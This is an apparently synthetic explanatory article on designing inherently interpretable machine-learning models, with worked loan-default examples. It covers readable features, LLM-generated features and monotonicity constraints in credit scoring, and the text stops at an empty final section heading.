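# Designing accurate models with built-in interpretability: choosing features and constraining architectures

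## What built-in interpretability means and the two choices it rests on

A predictive model has built-in interpretability, also called inherent or intrinsic interpretability, if its own structure shows how its inputs produce its output. One example is a one-page scoring sheet that a nurse can add up by hand. A neural network with thousands of weights usually lacks this property, so anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer must apply a second method after training. The difference matters most when a prediction decides something about a person, such as a loan, a diagnosis or bail.

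Designers who give up built-in interpretability usually do so for accuracy. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) propose a way to keep both. They advise designers to choose features that people can interpret, then constrain the architecture of a very flexible model until people can read it.

### A loan model and its parts

Suppose a lender keeps a table with one row per past mortgage. The first three columns are the features: the borrower's credit score (in the United States, usually a FICO score from 300 to 850), the loan-to-value ratio or LTV (the loan as a percentage of the property's value), and the delinquency status (whether the borrower is behind on payments). The final column records whether the borrower later defaulted. Training a model means finding a function of the features that fits the final column for past loans and, the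 lender hopes, for new ones.

A feature effect is the way the prediction changes as a feature changes. Some effects belong to one feature alone, and these are main effects. Others belong to two features jointly: a high LTV may add more risk for a borrower with a weak credit score than for one with a strong score, and no pair of separate curves can reproduce that pattern. This is a pairwise interaction. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use a standard decomposition that writes a model as a sum of such pieces. For the loan model, with one interaction, it reads:

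log-odds of default = μ + f₁(score) + f₂(LTV) + f₃(delinquency) + f₁₂(score, LTV)

The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. It lets the sum take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The constant μ is the sum's starting value, before any feature's contribution is added.

An example with invented numbers shows how to read the formula. Let μ be −3.0, which alone gives a default probability of 4.7%. A borrower has a credit score of 640 (+0.6), an LTV of 95% (+0.5) and no missed payments (−0.2), and the combination of low score and high LTV adds another 0.3. The total is −1.8, or a probability of about 14%. Anyone can check the addition, and a loan officer can dispute an individual term.

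That reading is local because it concerns one borrower. To give each feature a single number, Yang and colleagues split every pairwise interaction equally between its two features, so the credit score contributes 0.75 here, the LTV 0.65 and the delinquency status −0.2. A global reading covers the whole dataset, either by looking at the full curve f₁ across all scores or by ranking the features by how much their contributions vary between borrowers.

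The sum is readable only if it has few terms. A model with p features can have up to 2ᵖ − 1 separate effects, which is 7 for three features but more than a million for twenty, roughly the number of features in Sudjianto and Zhang's mortgage case study. A model restricted to main effects and pairwise interactions has at most p(p + 1)/2 effects, or 210 for twenty features. That is still a lot of plots, but a designer can prune them.

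### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe a trained model's behaviour. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME perturbs the inputs around one case and fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to credit each feature with its average contribution across all combinations of the other features. Both work on any model because neither needs access to the model's internals.

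PiML, a Python toolbox for banks and others, has separate commands for the two activities. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one command that reads a model's own structure and works only for interpretable models, and another that runs SHAP, LIME and similar methods on any model. The toolbox treats a model the user trained elsewhere as a black box, even if it is a plain regression, because it can access only the model's predictions.

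The best-known case for built-in interpretability is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be an interpretable model of equal accuracy, and the original would be unnecessary. So an explanation that is useful alongside a black box must differ from it in some cases. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the person facing the decision cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

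Even when a stand-in model matches the original's predictions, it may use different features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model could use race even if COMPAS does not. A lender could similarly conclude that its credit model uses postcodes because a stand-in does, even if postcodes were never an input to the credit model.

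Rudin also raises practical objections to black boxes. A team that explains a black box with a second model has to troubleshoot both. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and would know to allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, and at an error rate of 1% per input, more than half of all forms would contain a typing mistake. This last objection supports using fewer inputs, however the model is explained.

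The "must be wrong" argument is strongest against a stand-in model presented as the real reasoning. It is weaker against a modest summary, such as a statement that predictions fall on average as credit scores rise, which can be true without reproducing the model. Rudin largely accepts this and would prefer that people call them summaries of predictions, or trends.

It is hard to measure how accurate post-hoc methods are on a black box, because the true importance of each feature is unknown. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the methods on a model whose feature importances can be read off exactly. The model is an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of main effects and pairwise interactions built from many small decision trees. It was trained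 to detect past heart attacks in a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box, recovered the feature ranking with a rank correlation of 0.72 from 25 samples and 0.87 from 500, where 1 means identical order. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten.

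The test is slightly unfair to LIME, which was designed to explain single predictions, not to produce rankings over a whole population. Some of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of importance. Even so, these were errors about a model whose workings were visible.

Built-in interpretability and post-hoc explanation are less distinct than Rudin's title suggests. Yang and colleagues train ordinary ensembles of shallow decision trees, then run an algorithm that rearranges them into a sum of main effects and interactions. This explanation is produced after training, but it gives exactly the same predictions as the trees, so there is no separate model that could misrepresent them. The timing doesn't matter as long as the explanation is exact and short enough to read, which the shallow trees ensure in advance.

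### Interpretability as a set of constraints

Researchers do not agree on a definition of interpretability. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect more than a dozen published definitions. In some, "interpretable" and "explainable" are synonyms, in others they are opposites, and in at least one, interpretability depends on who is reading. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that designers cannot use the existing definitions to work out what to build.

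Rudin's answer is to let the field of application decide. In the first principle of Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an interpretable model is one that obeys constraints specific to its domain, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

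Here f is the model, zᵢ is one of the n rows of data, and the loss measures how badly f fits that row. The penalty is a soft constraint. For the loan model, it might add a small amount for every feature used, with the number C setting that amount. The last term is a hard constraint, for instance that predicted risk never rises as the credit score rises. Different domains call for different constraints. Using few inputs makes a model of tabular loan data easier to understand, but an image classifier that relied on a handful of pixels would still be hard to understand.

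The same group cautions that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. The group also expects the constraints to change during a project, as domain experts look at candidate models and say what bothers them. It sees little need for interpretability in low-stakes uses such as advertising.

More recently, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two places where a designer can put constraints, the optimisation problem and the architecture itself.

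### Features first, then a flexible model

Sudjianto and Zhang turn the general idea into a working order for tabular data. Features come first, because a readable curve is no help if nobody knows what its horizontal axis stands for. They list four grounds for choosing a feature:

- it has a real meaning in practice, as a credit score does for a lender;
- experts can say in which direction it should push the prediction;
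- causal discovery, a family of methods that look for cause and effect in data, marks it as a cause of the outcome;
- someone has engineered it in an interpretable way, for example as a sparse projection, a weighted sum of only a few original features.

For the model, they recommend starting with a universal approximator. The name comes from a group of theorems showing that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function across a bounded region, to within any margin of error, if the layer has enough units. One such function could be the true default risk for every combination of score and LTV within fixed limits. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a fixed non-linear curve, and the output adds up the results. With the common ReLU curve, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, each unit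 adds one bend to the function, and with enough bends the network can closely match any continuous shape.

The theorem establishes only that such a network exists. It does not guarantee that training will find the right weights or that the lender has enough loans to determine them, and it does not apply to borrowers outside the region.

Linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees are already easy to interpret, but Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) say in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* that these models predict less well on large, complex datasets. For example, if the true effect of LTV is flat up to 80% and steep beyond that, a straight line will miss it. A designer who starts from a flexible model instead can choose which constraints to add and see how each one affects the fit.

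A model can be flexible and have a tidy formula yet still be hard to interpret. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto work with the additive index model, a sum of curves, each applied to its own weighted sum of the features. With enough curves it is a universal approximator, but statisticians usually class it as uninterpretable because the weighted sums overlap, so nobody can tell what each curve contributes. It becomes interpretable only under further constraints, such as few curves, few features in each and little overlap between them.

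The universal approximation guarantee applies to the model only before the designer constrains it. Once the loan model is limited to main effects and pairwise interactions, it cannot represent a three-way interaction among score, LTV and delinquency, however many units it has. The recipe therefore assumes that the data do not require the functions it rules out. Rudin and colleagues doubt that starting with a flexible model is often necessary for tables with meaningful features, where they think most algorithms predict about equally well. Only tests on real data can show how much the constraints affect accuracy.

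### Rating a model with stars

Sudjianto and Zhang offer a template for comparing designs that rates a model on eight characteristics. A characteristic gets four stars if the model satisfies it automatically, three if a designer can easily impose it, two if a designer can impose it roughly, and one if the model cannot satisfy it. They rate each characteristic twice, once for local interpretation and once for global interpretation. Their worked example is the generalized linear model (GLM), a weighted sum of features followed by a fixed transformation. Logistic regression, the traditional tool for predicting default, is a GLM.

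| Characteristic | What makes the loan model easier to read | GLM, global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Score, LTV and delinquency make separate contributions that add up | 4 stars |
| Sparsity | Few features or components take part | 3 stars |
| Linearity | Each effect is a straight line, or flat | 4 stars |
| Smoothness | Effects have no jumps or kinks | 4 stars |
| Monotonicity | Risk can be made to fall steadily as the score rises | 3 stars |
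| Visualizability | A person can plot each effect directly | 4 stars |
| Projection | Any weighted sums use few features and overlap little | Not applicable |
| Segmentation | Borrowers fall into few groups with separate formulas | Not applicable |

A GLM is automatically additive, linear and smooth, at least before the final transformation, so the plot of each feature's effect is a straight line. For example, ten more points of credit score always shift the log-odds by the same amount, though not the probability. Sparsity and monotonicity need extra constraints, because an unconstrained GLM gives every feature some weight, and noisy data can produce a coefficient with the wrong sign. The designer can easily fix the first problem by adding a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and the second by restricting signs, such as forbidding a positive coefficient on the credit score.

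A GLM uses neither projection nor segmentation, so those rows do not apply. Both handle complexity that a plain sum cannot. Projection represents the joint effect of many features as one artificial feature, which people can plot but may struggle to name. Segmentation helps when a feature's effect differs between groups, as the effect of LTV might between borrowers who are up to date and those who have missed payments.

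Overall, the GLM gets four stars both locally and globally. The generalized additive model, which replaces each straight line with a curve, gets three and a half on both counts. A decision tree splits borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions and gets four stars locally but two and a half globally. The tree's reasoning about a single borrower is very clear: the score is below 640 and LTV is above 90%, so the risk is high. The general effect of LTV is harder to see because it has to be gathered from many branches, where LTV may appear with different thresholds or not at all. Sudjianto and Zhang see this as a general tradeoff of segmentation, which improves local clarity at the expense of global clarity.

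These ratings are the authors' judgments. They call the template qualitative because interpretability has no agreed quantitative measure, and they give no rule for combining the rows into the overall score, so another bank's validators could reasonably award different stars. The stars also rate a type of model, not a particular fitted model. A logistic regression on five hundred columns with cryptic names would get the same four stars as one on credit score, LTV and delinquency, because none of the eight rows concerns what the features mean.

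## Choosing features whose meaning people can state

Even a logistic regression is hard to understand if its features are obscure. If the log-odds of default rise by 0.4 for each extra unit of x12, a loan officer can check the arithmetic without knowing what x12 measures.

### A simple model that confused its users

A well-documented example comes from child protection. In the United States, local agencies receive reports of suspected abuse, and teams of screeners decide which to investigate, often in five to ten minutes per case. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model was a lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. It took 461 features, including parents' ages, past referrals and court involvement. It estimated the chance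 that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and converted this to a score from 1 to 20.

The researchers built a tool that listed how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and 13 screeners tried it on past cases. They rated the list helpful in 92% of their case analyses, but they had trouble with the features. The model included a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features for age bands, so one band could contribute a lot to the score while age itself contributed nothing. "Child has siblings" appeared with the value "False", where screeners would have said that the child has no siblings. One expert noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective".

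Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) look back on this project in *The Need for Interpretable Features* and conclude that the features, not the model or the type of explanation, caused most of the confusion and distrust. People had selected these features by hand and described them in plain English, which is all that many definitions of an interpretable feature require.

The conclusion rests on the researchers' reading of comments, and the counts in the earlier study are less clear. Of 12 written reasons for distrusting a prediction, three were that the model had missed a key fact, three were that the score clashed with the screener's own judgment, and only two concerned confusing information. The study also paired real case descriptions with synthetic feature values, which may have caused some mismatches, and it did not measure whether decisions improved. Still, the model was linear, so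 a complicated formula cannot explain the trouble with the age bands or the dates of birth.

The screeners had too many detailed features, whereas security analysts in another of the group's projects needed more detail. Some malware generates a long list of internet domain names and tries each one until it reaches the attacker. A model flagged infected machines using summary features, such as the number of failed domain lookups and how random the names looked. The analysts found the raw logs more useful because they needed to see which domains a machine had tried to contact before deciding what to do. For them, the useful addition was a link from each feature value to the log entries used to compute it.

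### Ten properties of a feature

Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition, and only one had measured interpretability directly with users. In place of a single label, they propose ten properties. With loan features as examples, these are:

| Property | What it requires | Loan example | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Credit score | Developers, theorists |
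| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | A number in place of the word "late" | Developers, theorists |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | LTV rescaled to an average of zero | Developers, theorists |
| Readable | Users know the words and codes | "Loan-to-value ratio", not x12 | Decision makers, people affected |
| Human-worded | Users would phrase it that way | "No missed payments", not "delinquent = FALSE" | Decision makers, people affected |
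| Understandable | It is a real quantity that users can reason about | LTV, not the logarithm of LTV | Decision makers, people affected |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it relates to the outcome | Missed payments, not the day of the week | Potentially everyone |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea users already have | Repayment burden, from income and debts | Potentially everyone |
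| Trackable | Users can follow it back to the raw data | An average balance shown with the monthly balances | Potentially everyone |
| Simulatable | Users can recompute it | LTV, from the loan and the property value | Potentially everyone |

Some of these properties imply others: a human-worded feature is always readable, a model-ready feature is always compatible, and a simulatable feature is always trackable. But a predictive feature may not be meaningful. The missing dates of birth helped the child-welfare model predict but made no sense to screeners. A feature that everyone expects to matter may also turn out to have no predictive power. Even a feature that is both predictive and meaningful may not cause the outcome.

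The last column is only a starting point. Fairness auditors may want features exactly as the model receives them or translated into everyday terms, depending on their expertise and what they are checking. Decision makers' needs also differ. Child-welfare screeners needed meaningful, understandable and human-worded features because they trusted their existing process and wanted to use the model to find things they had missed. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery were used to seeing a patient's full vital signs, so they needed features they could recompute from those records.

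### How data preparation changes a feature

Developers usually transform features before training, and many of these transformations make the features harder to interpret. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with data on forest plots. One plot has an elevation of 3,179 metres. Standardization, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, turns this into 0.784. Sorting elevations into bands of equal width turns it into "medium", which covers 2,525 to 3,192 metres. Sorting them by ecological zone turns it into "subalpine", which a forester would understand immediately.

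| Transformation | What it adds | What it can destroy | Repair for display |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot coding (a yes-or-no column for each category) | Compatibility | Human wording | Merge the columns back into one category |
| Standardization | Model-readiness | Understandability | Return to the original units |
| Imputation (filling gaps with estimates) | Compatibility | Trackability | Mark the estimated values |
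| Equal-width bands | Sometimes accuracy | Understandability | Use bands with a real-world meaning |
| Principal component analysis (replacing features with weighted sums of them) | Fewer inputs | Readability | List the original features in each sum |
| Averages and totals | Fewer things to read | Trackability | Link to the underlying records |
| A formula for an abstract concept | A familiar idea | Sight of the separate ingredients | Show the formula |

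Some of these repairs are exact. Suppose a linear model uses a standardized LTV, z = (LTV − 75)/15, with a coefficient of 0.45. Then:

0.45 × z = 0.03 × LTV − 2.25

The lender can show an effect of 0.03 per percentage point of LTV and move the −2.25 into the model's constant without changing any prediction. Merging one-hot columns is also exact in an additive model, because the category's contribution is the sum of the columns' contributions. The *Sibyl* team did this with the age features. Imputation can't be undone because the true value was never in the data, so the display can only warn the user.

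Grouping features into a concept for display alone is riskier. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises defendants' scores if they are Black. A developer could hide this by reporting race under the broad label "socioeconomic factors". Building the concept into the model as a feature and publishing its formula is safer, because users then read the same quantity that the model uses. Zytek and colleagues also warn that if designers admit only features that people already find meaningful, the model may lose accuracy and miss real but unexpected patterns.

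### Screening features before training

A designer can turn these properties into six checks for each candidate feature:

1. Name it in the user's words. A loan officer should be able to say what a high value means without a codebook.
2. Trace it to raw data. Someone should be able to find the record behind any value and, ideally, recompute it.
3. Check its unit and order. An LTV of 0.95 in one system may be 95 in another, and a credit score of 9999 may mean "missing". Experts can fix the direction of an effect only when they know which end of the scale is which.
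4. Check that the lender will know its value at the time of prediction.
5. Look for proxies and near-duplicates. A proxy stands in for something else, as a postcode can for race. Near-duplicates split one effect between two columns, so neither contribution makes sense alone.
6. Decide whether to undo standardization, one-hot coding or imputation for display.

The fourth check is easy to overlook. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) predict whether readers will find an Amazon book review helpful, partly from its total number of helpfulness votes. Readers cast those votes after the review appears, so the model could not rate a new review. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more careful team at Stanford examined only notes written before treatment when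 it built features to predict whether prostate cancer would return.

Now suppose a lender scores its existing mortgages on 1 January for the risk of default over the following year. It is considering five features:

| Feature | What the checks find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score on 1 January | Officers know it, and a higher score is better. They can trace it to a credit report but cannot recompute it, because the formula is proprietary. | Keep, and mark any imputed scores |
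| LTV on 1 January | Anyone can recompute it from the loan balance and property value. LTV at the start of the loan is a near-duplicate. | Keep one version, shown as a percentage |
| Delinquency status on 1 January | The meaning is clear, but one-hot coding has split it into columns such as "delinquent_30 = FALSE". | Keep, shown as "no missed payments" or "one payment behind" |
| Neighbourhood stability index | The name is readable, but the index is an average of local default rates by postcode and may stand in for race. | Reject |
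| Number of collection calls | The total includes calls made after 1 January, some of them because the borrower had defaulted. | Reject |

The collection calls would probably make the model look very accurate in testing, because they partly record the outcome it predicts. The lender could count only the calls made before 1 January, but that count would largely duplicate delinquency status. The problem with the neighbourhood index is harder to notice because it isn't apparent from the index's name. The lender has to look at the formula and then test how well the index predicts borrowers' race.

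### Features from language models

Naming and extracting features by hand takes a lot of expert time. The Stanford oncologists and data scientists spent about a year doing it with records from 147 patients. They then built SNOW, a chain of language-model agents that proposes features, extracts them from each note, checks a sample of the results and writes code to combine them. Wang and colleagues compared the handmade features with SNOW's in a logistic regression that predicted recurrence within five years. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a recurrence above a random patient without one.

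Basic records alone gave an AUC of 0.691. Adding the clinicians' features raised it to 0.771, and adding SNOW's instead raised it to 0.761. The AUC was 0.732 when a language model extracted the clinicians' list of features under detailed instructions. The team tried 14 ways of turning the notes into numerical features that have no clinical definition, such as word counts and embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text). None improved on the basic records.

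Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, so different results for a few patients could reverse the ranking of SNOW and the clinicians. SNOW runs automatically, but its designers modelled it on the process the oncologists had worked out by hand.

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten yes-or-no features and answer them for each case. A logistic regression then made the prediction from those answers, much as some neural networks predict from a layer of named concepts. Over 15 rounds, the language model received the regression's errors and replaced weak features. On HELOC, a dataset of applicants for credit secured on their homes, the regression classified 69.0% of applicants correctly with the final features, against 65.3% with the first ten. When the language model classified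 applicants directly, it was right 50.7% of the time, close to chance, and labeled about 80% of them risky.

However, HELOC is already a table of numbers, and the researchers did not compare their method with a logistic regression on the original columns. The named features worked better than asking this language model for a verdict, but this does not show that a lender needs a language model to write thresholds such as "fewer than 15 satisfactory trades".

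Free text is a more natural use. Barlier and Skrlj had GPT-5.4 propose about 90 categorical features per round, each with a name, a description and a fixed list of values. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, then labelled every text, and a selection algorithm kept at most ten features. They compared models with and without these features:

| Task | AUC without text | With ten named features | With embeddings instead |
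|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a Kickstarter project succeeds, using its title | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| Whether an Amazon book review is helpful | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| Whether a Stack Overflow programming question is high quality | 0.854 | 0.932 | 0.951 |

Named features, which are easier to read than embeddings, were also more accurate on two of the three tasks. Combining both with a third representation built from word frequencies gave the best results on all three tasks, but it put unnamed features back into the model.

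Language models can also move complexity out of the predictive model and into its features. In *MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt depends on the type of model that will use the features. For logistic regression, it encourages non-linear transformations and combinations, because a linear formula cannot produce them. This raised the regression's AUC from 0.756 to 0.786 when predicting deaths in intensive care. The formula is still a weighted sum, but if its terms are complicated formulas, a clinician may find it no easier to read than a more flexible model of the original measurements.

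Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, tested reliability more directly by giving six language models eight datasets and asking, for each one, which features matter most, whether each feature raises or lowers the chance of the outcome, and which threshold best separates the two classes. Reliability varied widely between datasets and between questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was especially good at picking out the important features in a dataset of 1,000 credit cases, but much worse at judging the direction of their effects. Longer descriptions of the features sometimes made its answers worse.

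Lim and Yoon then scored ten sets of generated features on the same three points and kept the best three. On the credit data, with only four labelled examples for training, this raised the AUC from 0.523 to 0.578, the largest gain in the study. A real lender with so few examples would need an expert to supply the correct answers for the scoring. The six models are small or several generations old, so newer ones may do better. Lim and Yoon took the correct answers from correlations in each dataset, so they would mark a sound medical or financial relationship from a language model as wrong if the sample happened to contradict it.

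Other papers report similar results. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, describes generated features as "often semantically plausible but statistically weak". *MOTIF* (2026) reports more than 30 attempts to use a language model to extend or modify a curated set of 30 features of chemical compounds, for example by adding estimates of ionization energy. The generated values were too noisy to help.

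### Readable names that mislead

Language models seem to rely partly on the names of features. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), replacing names and category labels with codes such as a01 raised the average error across eight datasets by 1.1 percentage points. The increase was 2.5 points on COMPAS data but 0.2 on HELOC, well within the margin of error. If a language model uses names as evidence, a wrong name could cause it to make mistakes, as it could a loan officer.

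Among the ten HELOC features from Butler and colleagues, the third most heavily weighted is "recent illegal-trade activity", and the fourth is "low legal-trade share". In a credit report, a trade is an account, so an "illegal trade" is probably a garbled label for an account with missed payments. Butler and colleagues say that a credit officer could check each feature against a report, but the officer would not find an illegal trade there. A lender that copied the phrase into a refusal letter would seem to accuse the applicant of a crime. Accuracy tests would not reveal the mistake, because renaming a column does not change the predictions.

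A feature with a clear name can also measure something other than what the name suggests. One of the strongest features in the Amazon model is "inspection depth", with values from "glance level" to "systematic inspection". Its full definition refers to the depth of inspection apparent from the review, so someone who skimmed a book but writes well could score higher than someone who read it closely and wrote two sentences. Barlier and Skrlj judged their features by how much they improved predictions, and report no comparison between the labels and human readers' judgments. A feature can improve predictions without matching those judgments, since a label that tracks writing style may still predict which reviews people find helpful.

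Butler and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of extracted features separately from the accuracy of the final model. SNOW has an agent for this, but that agent is also a language model and may share the extractor's mistakes. A lender could instead ask two loan officers to label a few hundred documents without seeing the language model's answers, then compare all three sets of labels. If the officers disagree, the feature's definition is too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the language model, the extraction is wrong. If all three sets agree but the feature's name implies more than the labels measure, the lender can rename the feature, for example from "inspection depth" to "review sounds thorough".

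## Fixing the direction of an effect from expert knowledge

Loan officers who know what a feature means can often tell the direction of its effect. Nearly all would agree that the risk of default falls as credit score rises, though few could draw the exact curve. Sudjianto and Zhang include such knowledge among their reasons for choosing a feature. A designer can also build this knowledge into the model, so that quirks in the training data can't reverse the direction of the effect.

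### What monotonicity requires

The mathematical name for a one-way effect is monotonicity. A model f is increasing in feature j if raising that feature, with the others held fixed, never lowers the prediction. In symbols, for every setting of the other features:

if xⱼ ≤ xⱼ′, then f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₚ) ≤ f(x₁, …, xⱼ′, …, xₚ)

For a decreasing effect, the second inequality is reversed. When f is smooth, an increasing effect means that the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ is at least zero everywhere. The definition allows f to be flat in places. The condition is the same whether f is the log-odds or the probability of default, because the two always rise together.

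The words "with the others held fixed" matter when a lender computes features from raw data. If a feature rises whenever the raw quantity rises, and the model rises with the feature, then the model also rises with the raw quantity. Many common credit features don't meet the first condition, as Tan (2026) points out in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. One is the trend in a borrower's card balance over six months, which looks better if the first month's balance is higher and worse if the last month's is. So even with a constraint on the trend, more debt could still improve the score.

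### Choosing signs and checking the coding

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) sets out a protocol for credit models. Each feature gets +1 if higher values should mean more risk, −1 if they should mean less, and 0 if the model may decide for itself. A sign of +1 or −1 needs support from economic reasoning and earlier research. The designer then looks for evidence in the training data alone, and checks that the numerical codes run in the same order as the thing they describe. Features with ambiguous evidence stay free. For the loan model, the result might look like this:

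| Feature | Sign | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | −1 | Make sure that no code such as 9999 stands for "missing" |
| LTV | +1 | Make sure that every row uses the same unit |
| Months behind on payments | +1 | Find out what zero and negative codes mean |
| Borrower's age | 0 | Risk may fall with age and then rise again |
| Marital status | 0 | The categories have no natural order |

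A constraint can make the effect of a coding error worse. An unconstrained model can learn from the data that borrowers with a miscoded score of 9999 default at an ordinary rate. If the model's predicted risk is constrained to decrease as the score rises, it has to rate these borrowers at least as safe as otherwise identical borrowers with a perfect 850.

The designer should check a sign using only the training data, because if signs are chosen by their test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy on new loans. The designer can plot the default rate in each band of the feature, then fit an unconstrained model and plot its partial dependence, which is its average prediction as that one feature varies. If the curves broadly follow the experts' direction, the designer can keep the sign. If they don't, someone has to find out why, and if nobody can, the feature should stay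 unconstrained.

A monotonic constraint can go wrong when only some of a feature's values have a clear order. A widely used dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan records a repayment status for each month. Codes from 1 upward give the number of months a payment is late, so their order is clear. But 0 means the customer used revolving credit, −1 means they paid in full, and −2 means they did not use the card. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, say they are unsure how these three codes should relate to risk. Requiring predicted risk never to fall as the code rises imposes an order on them anyway, and the model must then rate customers who did not use their card as no riskier than otherwise identical customers.

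Marital status in the same dataset is 0 for others, 1 for married, 2 for single and 3 for divorced. Koklev gives this column an increasing constraint, reasoning that single people and others default more often than married people. But "others" has the code 0, so the constraint forces the model to rate them no riskier than married customers, which contradicts this reasoning. Koklev's increasing constraint on the credit limit is also doubtful, since lenders tend to give larger limits to customers they consider safe. Chen and Ye dropped marital status, gender, education and age to avoid possible discrimination. Their ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.786 with these features and 0.789 without them.

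Data sometimes contradict a sensible expectation about the direction of an effect. In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises as the September payment goes from on time to three months late, but it is lower at four months than at three. Chen and Ye suggest two explanations. Lenders often pass old debts to collection agencies, whose aggressive methods get some of them paid. People with a record of default also struggle to get new credit, so the worst risks may be missing from the sample. The first explanation is similar to the one for a well-known pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

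When Chen and Ye trained an additive network without constraints, its curve for the September status fell beyond two months. With constraints, the curve did not fall but was almost flat beyond two months, which they call incorrect in practice. A constraint that stops a curve from falling cannot make it rise as experts expect.

### Comparisons between features

A credit model can have the right sign on every feature and still penalize a shorter payment delay more than a longer one. Lenders often record late payments in separate columns by length of delay. Each column should raise the predicted risk, and a 90-day delay should raise it more than a 30-day delay. Constraints on one feature at a time cannot enforce that ordering.

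Chen and Ye call it pairwise monotonicity. Let u count the more serious events and v the less serious ones. Adding c serious events should then raise the risk at least as much as adding c minor ones:

f(u + c, v) ≥ f(u, v + c), for every c > 0

In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) distinguish a weak and a strong version of pairwise monotonicity. The weak version applies only when the two features, u and v, start out equal. It suits recent and older credit applications, because one recent application should count for more than one older application, but nobody can say in advance whether five recent applications are worse than two recent and three older ones. The strong version applies from any starting point. It suits long and short delays, because another long delay should always be at least as bad as another short one.

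An additive model can satisfy the sign constraints and fit all the available data, yet violate the strong version. This is Chen and Ye's example:

| Delays over 60 days | Delays of 30–59 days | True default risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The additive model calculates the last row by adding 0.30 and 0.20. If no borrower in the data has one delay of each length, no accuracy test will reveal the error. But a borrower with both delays would have an incentive to let the shorter one run past 60 days, because the predicted risk would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

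Chen and Ye found the same problem in a model trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. They had already imposed increasing effects and the weak comparisons. For a borrower with one delay each of 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more, the three contributions were 0.8, 1.4 and 1.7, a total of 3.9. Replacing the 30–59 day delay with a second 60–89 day delay lowered the total to 3.4.

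This happens because the effect of late payments levels off. A first delay matters a great deal, but a fifth adds little. In an additive model, the strong comparison requires the curve for long delays to be at least as steep at every point as the curve for short delays is at its steepest. If the curve for long delays is flat at even one point, the curve for short delays can't rise at all, and short delays have no effect on the prediction. Chen and Ye avoid this by fitting the late-payment features jointly, as one block of an otherwise additive model. This changed the two totals to 3.1 and 3.2, which is the right order. The AUC was 0.802, against 0.800 for the purely additive version, so comparing accuracy would hardly have shown which model was fairer.

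### Enforcing a sign in trees

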